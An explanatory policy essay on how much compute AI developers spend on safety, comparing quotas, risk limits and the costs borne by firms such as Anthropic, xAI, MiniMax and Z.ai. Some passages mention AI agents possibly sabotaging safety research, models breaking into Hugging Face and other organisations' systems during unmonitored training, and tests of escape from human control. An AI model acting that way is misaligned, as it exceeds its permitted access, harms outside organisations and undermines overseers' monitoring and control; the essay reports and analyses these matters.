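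### Whether safety research could use the compute

Critics of a fixed percentage can argue that safety research is short of ideas and people. Bengio and colleagues themselves wrote that developers can't solve safety problems simply by training bigger models with more compute, and that some may need breakthroughs. Staff numbers also support the critics' argument. In the third quarter of 2026, 25% of Anthropic's compute spending was about $10 billion at an annual rate. If all 600 or so technical safety researchers in the 2025 census had worked there, each would have had $16 million of compute a year.

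Some safety work can use compute on that scale without many more people. AI Futures Project gives the example of monitoring, which at OpenAI already adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. Under the group's proposal, a company could also meet its minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

AI agents could use far more compute if they can do safety research well, but an untrustworthy agent could sabotage the work. Because of that risk, AI Futures Project suggests, as an alternative to minimum shares, that companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. A large quota is therefore most useful to a company that already has good reason to trust its agents, and the company may need safety research to establish that trust.

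A minimum set in money, such as the one-third that Bengio and colleagues propose, partly avoids the problem because the company could spend it on training researchers and paying outside testers as well as on chips.

### Relabelling and publication

A quota also gives companies a reason to label more of their work as safety. This can happen without anyone falsifying a record. In 2024, for example, OpenAI described its 20% promise in broader terms, as covering safety efforts across the company. Better definitions and audits would help, but whether some dual-purpose work counts as safety would still be arguable.

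The AI Futures Project would try to remove the incentive by making companies publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

Publication could make the research less useful, however. A company that had to release all its code might keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments, and results from older systems might not apply to the newest ones. The group would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design and let researchers ask auditors for other exceptions. Each exception would give companies some room to hide capabilities work. In estimating the effects of its 25% minimum, the group assumes that safety research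 would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, on top of the 5% that companies are openly allowed.

### Committing before anyone knows the returns

Nobody has measured how much an extra percentage point of compute spent on safety reduces the risk of catastrophe, which weakens the case for 25% over 10% or 40%. It is also a reason not to wait for the right number, because researchers need compute to run large safety experiments and find out what they achieve.

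Gan tested how much is lost by committing early. The regulator had to choose one constant split before learning which of 13 sets of assumptions about safety research was true. These differed in how productive the research was and how well its results carried over to stronger models, among other things. In the ten sets where safety work didn't also advance capabilities, the chosen split came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant split on the same grid of options, at the 11.5% limit. The options within the limit were the same in all ten, and their ranking hardly changed. Where safety work did advance capabilities, not knowing this in advance could raise the probability of catastrophe by about 5 or 6 percentage points.

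This supports committing early if extra safety compute is known to help, but not by how much. Gan kept the square-root returns in all 13 versions, so the test doesn't address critics' concern that extra compute might achieve almost nothing.

Developers also have a practical reason to commit compute to safety early. According to its securities filing, Anthropic buys most of its compute under contracts made well before it uses the chips, so if a safety team waits until it has a good idea, other teams may have already claimed the capacity. If the team has no good use for its reserved chips, the company can use them to serve customers. It therefore loses fairly little by reserving too many, provided that the rules allow it to move the chips.

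### Why a constant share may be the wrong target

AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares for safety work but considers them worse than a well-run limit on risk. A constant share adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, and the group would rather slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with alignment research.

If Gan's best schedules slow capabilities at all, they do so early, because an early delay gives researchers more time before every later capability level. The disagreement is largely about how much advanced AI will help safety research. The main version of Gan's model holds the productivity of safety research constant. Productivity would have to rise at least 3.2-fold as AI improves for the best schedule to move safety compute later relative to customers' compute. An increase of that size seems plausible if AI agents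 transform safety research.

Under a limit on risk, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's plans, and the company would have to keep it below a set level. In AI Futures Project's example, the limit averages about 1% a month for each of three companies. A risk limit would reward measures that don't count toward a compute share, such as choosing a less efficient model whose reasoning people can read, or withdrawing a model that staff caught misbehaving.

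The limit on risk would also depend on assessors whose estimates nobody can check against past catastrophes. Companies would press them for low numbers, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A compute share is a cruder target, but cheating is easier to prove. The group would therefore start with simpler limits, including compute shares, and introduce the limit on risk once governments had assessors who could enforce it.

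## What the figures imply for developers that lag on safety

A rule that every developer spend the same share on safety would burden small and large companies differently, because some safety costs grow with the compute a company uses while others stay about the same whatever its size. Only some laggards, the developers that do markedly less safety work than the leading ones, could therefore plausibly blame the cost.

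### Fixed and proportional costs

The cost of monitoring and classifiers rises with the amount of text a company's models produce, so twice as much text costs roughly twice as much to check. The costs of a core team, evaluation tools and a research programme are largely fixed. For example, writing a test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon takes the same work whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

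If F is the fixed cost per year, C the yearly compute budget and v the proportional cost as a fraction of compute, then

$$\text{safety share}=\frac{F}{C}+v$$

Assume F is $50 million, which might pay for 30 people at $1 million each and $20 million of compute for experiments and tests. Assume also that v is 5%.

| Compute budget | Fixed part | Proportional part | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
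| $10 billion | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| $500 million | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| $50 million | 100% | 5% | 105% |

In the last row, the company would spend more on safety than on all its computing. This is possible because F includes salaries, which don't come out of the compute budget. The fixed and proportional costs are equal when C is F/v, or $1 billion here. With a larger compute budget, a company's safety spending depends mostly on how much of its compute it monitors.

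In practice v also differs between companies, because each safety measure applies to only part of a company's compute. Suppose classifiers take up 5% of the compute used to serve customers. Anthropic used about 40% of its 2025 compute to serve customers, so the classifiers would take up about 2% of its total. Z.ai used less than 5% of its compute that way in the first half of 2025, so the same classifiers would take up about 0.2% of its total.

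Z.ai also releases the weights of its models, which lets other people run copies on their own machines. It can't screen that use, so it doesn't pay for screening. But it also can't recall a model once the weights are out, so it has more reason to test thoroughly before release, including for what others might train the model to do. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had trained its open model gpt-oss on biological and hacking tasks to estimate the worst case. It did no such training for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private. Releasing weights therefore moves some of the cost from v to F, and F is harder for a small company to pay.

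### The budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai show how heavy the fixed cost can be. Epoch AI's breakdown of their accounts puts compute spending, for research and inference together, at $180 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and $192 million for Z.ai in the first six. At those rates, full-year spending would be $240 million at MiniMax and $384 million at Z.ai. With the same F and v as before, the safety share would be 26% at MiniMax and 18% at Z.ai.

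Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give lower twelve-month totals for research compute, at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. Those totals would raise the shares to 40% and 28%. But they are hard to reconcile with Epoch's breakdown, in which MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in nine of the same twelve months. For Z.ai, the two sets of figures imply that research compute rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. That seems unlikely, since CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that the company's research and development expenses grew 44.9% in 2025.

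The annualised figures are probably the better guide, at least for Z.ai. Its research and development expenses were 1.59 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026), and 3.18 billion for the whole year, so doubling the first-half figure gives almost exactly the full-year total.

Spending $50 million on safety staff and research would be a lot for either company, since MiniMax's entire payroll was running at $64 million a year and Z.ai's at $144 million. Z.ai reported a safety team of "10+" technical staff to the Future of Life Institute, which is far smaller than the team in the example. At an assumed $500,000 a person, ten people would cost $5 million a year, or 1.3% of Z.ai's annualised compute spending.

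The safety share shrinks as the companies grow. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, up by a third, according to its interim results. That is about $590 million a year at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. If compute was still about 83% of those expenses, as it was a year earlier, Z.ai was spending roughly $490 million a year on research compute, and the safety share in the example would fall to 15%.

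MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development in the same six months, almost the same as Z.ai. Its *Interim Results Announcement* (2026) reports a gross profit of only $20.8 million on revenue of $116.6 million. A $50 million safety programme would therefore cost more than a year's gross profit, but only about 8% of a year's research and development spending. Investors already fund most of that spending, so whether MiniMax can afford the programme depends largely on whether they would fund safety too.

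### Reusing published methods

A small developer doesn't have to discover everything for itself. Suppose that $35 million of the $50 million goes on finding out which safety methods work. The other $15 million goes on applying them: adapting each method to the company's own models, running the tests and having somebody available when an alarm goes off. If published work replaces a fraction r of the research, then

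$$F=15+35\,(1-r)\ \text{million dollars}$$

With r at 80%, the fixed cost falls to $22 million.

| Company and compute budget | Share with F at $50 million | Share with F at $22 million |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2025 rate ($240 million) | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| Z.ai, 2025 rate ($384 million) | 18.0% | 10.7% |
| Z.ai, estimated 2026 rate ($490 million) | 15.2% | 9.5% |
| Anthropic, 2025 ($6.8 billion) | 5.7% | 5.3% |

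Reusing published safety work lowers MiniMax's share by almost 12 percentage points and Anthropic's by less than half a point. Leading developers that publish this work therefore help small companies much more than they could help one another.

Some of this material is already free. Olmo 3's open recipe includes the safety conversations that Tice and colleagues used, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it was releasing its tests of how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. Published designs can also lower v. For example, Anthropic's newer classifiers cut the overhead from 24% to about 1%.

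Outside testers can also take over part of the work. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute. In July 2025 the institute published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and rated nine of them medium risk. Shared tests save each company the cost of building its own. However, most of the institute's results are anonymous, so they put little public pressure on any one developer.

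An r of 80% may be too optimistic. If followers could copy what works, they should need fewer experiments and spend more of their research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu found only weak signs of this. Final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo models. Epoch AI concludes elsewhere that learning from the leaders hasn't removed the followers' experiment costs. That evidence concerns capabilities research, which companies try to keep secret. Safety methods may be easier to copy because their inventors want others to use them, but someone still has to test whether a method works on a different model.

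### Three readings of low safety spending

The low shares of compute and staff that companies report for safety could mean three things. Safety may be a small part of a large budget, in which case a rich developer that lags on safety could easily pay for it and has some other reason for not doing so. The shares may also reflect only what companies chose to spend, which may be much less than adequate safety would cost. Or the main burden of safety work may be that it delays models or makes them perform worse, which these shares barely capture. More than one of these can be true of the same company.

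### Rich laggards

SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer xAI, is the clearest case of a developer that has money but lags on safety. xAI's safety team reportedly had two or three people, yet SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $51.3 billion in cash on September 30. SpaceX's AI business had $16.44 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), which is more than $50 million every seven hours.

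Capital spending is a poor stand-in for C, because it buys equipment that lasts for years and some of it serves other companies. But the conclusion doesn't depend on getting C right. If xAI's own models used $10 billion of compute a year, the example's fixed and proportional costs would come to $550 million, or about 1% of the cash. The AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. The extra cost would have made that loss about 9% larger, which would have been unwelcome but hardly impossible to afford.

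A shortage of chips doesn't explain the small safety effort either. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents part of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists these leases among the reasons SpaceX's AI revenue overtook that of Starlink, its satellite internet service. SpaceX could use some of the rented chips for safety work, but it would lose the rent on them.

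Former employees give other reasons. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports a former employee's claim that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model and regarded safety measures as censorship. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which an engineer, Devin Kim, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. The former employee is anonymous and Kim's claims are allegations, but both accounts are consistent with xAI's tiny safety team, and neither mentions money.

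Comparing xAI with Z.ai makes cost an even less likely explanation. Z.ai had at least ten technical safety staff while spending about $590 million a year on research and development, or at most $59 million for each. xAI had up to three in March 2026, when SpaceX's capital spending on AI was running at $31 billion a year, or about $10 billion for each. These are different kinds of spending, and the two counts may define safety staff differently, but these differences can't account for a roughly 170-fold gap.

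Grades in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index don't closely follow wealth. The three developers with the best grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all have very large budgets. But Z.ai scored 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, about the same as the cloud business of Alibaba, a far larger company, at 0.87, and higher than xAI at 0.65. Between the previous edition and this one, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though both had plenty of money throughout. The index grades practices and disclosure, so a company that spent heavily on safety but kept the work private would score badly.

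Legal requirements may explain part of Z.ai's position, and the small developer evidently found the money to meet them. The institute's reviewers thought that its rating largely reflected Chinese regulation. An earlier edition, from December 2025, noted that binding Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave companies there a stronger baseline on some measures than their Western counterparts.

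### Whether the leaders spend enough

Matching the leaders' share of spending on safety may not be enough for a laggard, because OpenAI's conduct suggests that its spending was inadequate as recently as July 2026. The company had not been monitoring some training runs in which models used tools, and it extended monitoring to those runs after its models broke into Hugging Face. An outsider who measured OpenAI's monitoring costs in June would have recorded less than the company soon decided it needed.

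The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company more than a D+ for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control, and panel members called the existing attempts "entirely inadequate". They were judging the quality of the plans, which more money might not have improved. Their low grades are still a reason not to treat any company's current share of resources devoted to safety as a safe standard.

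If adequate safety needed ten times the fixed programme, or $500 million a year, and five times the proportional cost, or 25% of compute spending, the total would equal 30% of compute spending for a developer that spends $10 billion on compute and 125% for one that spends $500 million. The larger developer could pay this by giving up a good deal of growth, but the smaller one could not pay it at any plausible level of commitment. It would have to rely on others' research, merge with a larger company or stop building models that need such a programme. How much small developers can be blamed for lagging therefore depends on what adequate safety costs, which nobody has measured.

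Spending to date can also overstate the long-run cost of safety. The first version of a safeguard is often wasteful, as Anthropic's early classifiers were, and a company that waits may get the same protection for much less. A company that lags on safety can use this to argue for delay, but the argument is stronger if its models trail the frontier by a year than if they are already dangerous enough to need the safeguard.

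### Delay and lost performance

Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that Musk told xAI's staff in February 2026 that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", and that the company moving faster would become the leader. For a manager who believes this, the main drawback of a safety test is the weeks spent waiting for its result, and a $50 million expense hardly matters.

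Economists have studied this incentive for a decade. In the racing models that Gan cites, developers may neglect safety because taking more care risks finishing second. Industry insiders also told Mills that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026). But people who profit from racing have an interest in calling it unavoidable, so their word alone is weak evidence.

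The way the leading companies qualify their promises is stronger evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line, and some cited what competitors might do. Anthropic and OpenAI called for the option of a slowdown, but only if several companies in several countries stopped together. All four companies pay for safety teams, so they were evidently more willing to spend money on safety than to fall behind. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training on their own, but only after their models had got into other organisations' systems.

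The fixed cost can itself delay a small developer's research. Gan assumes that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses. Suppose a developer can't raise more money and has to take the $50 million out of its research compute. With OpenAI's 2024 research compute of $5 billion, a year-long project would finish about two days late. With the $216 million that Denain and Wu give for Z.ai, it would finish about seven weeks late, and with MiniMax's $141 million, almost three months late. Gan designed the assumption for a frontier developer, so these delays are only a rough guide, but they show why a small company could lose its place in the market over a sum that a large one would barely notice.

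Developers also reduce risk by limiting what their models can do or which versions they release. Tencent limited the cybersecurity data used to train its Hy4 model in order to reduce the risk of misuse (Chang, 2026, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*). Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro and that Alibaba kept a more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. None of these decisions needs much compute, and leaving out training data may even save some. The company would therefore report a safety share of almost zero for such a measure, even though it could lose customers as a result.

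Lagging developers skip some safety work that would neither delay a release nor reduce a model's performance. A company that has already tested its model can write up the results in a few weeks without delaying the release. Yet Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 in which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. In July 2026 Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published safety framework, although a framework is only a document. Some companies may have feared the legal or commercial consequences of publishing bad results, and others may have had no results to publish.

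### Telling inability from unwillingness

A company that says it can't afford safety makes a claim that outsiders can test. Suppose that it can bear a safety share of at most b. It can then afford the programme once its compute budget reaches

$$C=\frac{F}{b-v}$$

With b at 10% and v at 5%, the threshold is $1 billion if the company does all its own research and $440 million if published methods bring F down to $22 million. Z.ai's estimated $490 million is between the two. If cost was holding Z.ai back, and it can reuse as much published work as the example assumes, its safety effort should grow substantially over the next year or two. The "10+" staff it reported in 2026 can serve as a baseline, and the Future of Life Institute could ask for the exact number in its next survey. Z.ai's revenue rose fivefold in the year to June 2026. If it kept growing at that rate and the team stayed at ten,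 that would suggest the company was unwilling to do more safety work.

Falling costs are a better test than rising budgets of whether cost keeps developers from adopting safety measures, because a growing company usually hires more people of every kind. In January 2026, Anthropic published a design for classifiers with an overhead of about 1%. If cost had been the obstacle for other developers that serve customers directly, more of them should have started using classifiers after that date. Nobody keeps a public record of which developers use classifiers, so a regulator or a survey would first have to collect one, including when each developer started. It would also need to record which companies release their weights, since classifiers do little for a model that anyone can run without them.

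Chinese developers' behaviour in late 2026 is close to a natural experiment. Tencent promised documentation for Hy4 when it launched the model on November 4, then published an 81-page account that included outside evaluations of severe risks (Tencent, 2026). According to Thorbecke, it was the first major Chinese AI company to do so. In the same period, DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.

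Pressure to do safety work increased that autumn, while no one has reported that the work became cheaper. China's government issued a framework in September that added loss of control to its list of risks, and officials announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Tencent and Alibaba could have paid for these measures years earlier, so incentives seem to explain their change. The cause is harder to judge at Z.ai, whose revenue and research budget were growing at the same time. Thorbecke describes what the companies published and commissioned but not what they spent, and a company can publish a long report without doing much more safety work.

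A legal requirement can show more clearly whether small developers skip a safety test because they can't afford it or because they choose not to run it. If every small developer soon passes the required test without a subsidy, they could afford it all along. If some withdraw their models or sell themselves to larger companies, the cost was a real obstacle. Regulators would have to track the companies that left as well as those that complied, because counting only those that complied would make the rule look more affordable than it was.

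An agreement binding rivals to the same timetable would test whether delay is the obstacle. A developer that feared only falling behind should then accept the slower safety measures it had refused before. A public institute could run a similar test without a treaty by offering small developers free evaluations that finish before their planned release dates. A company that declined could not blame money or delay, though it might still have an honest reason, such as not trusting the institute to protect an unreleased model from theft.
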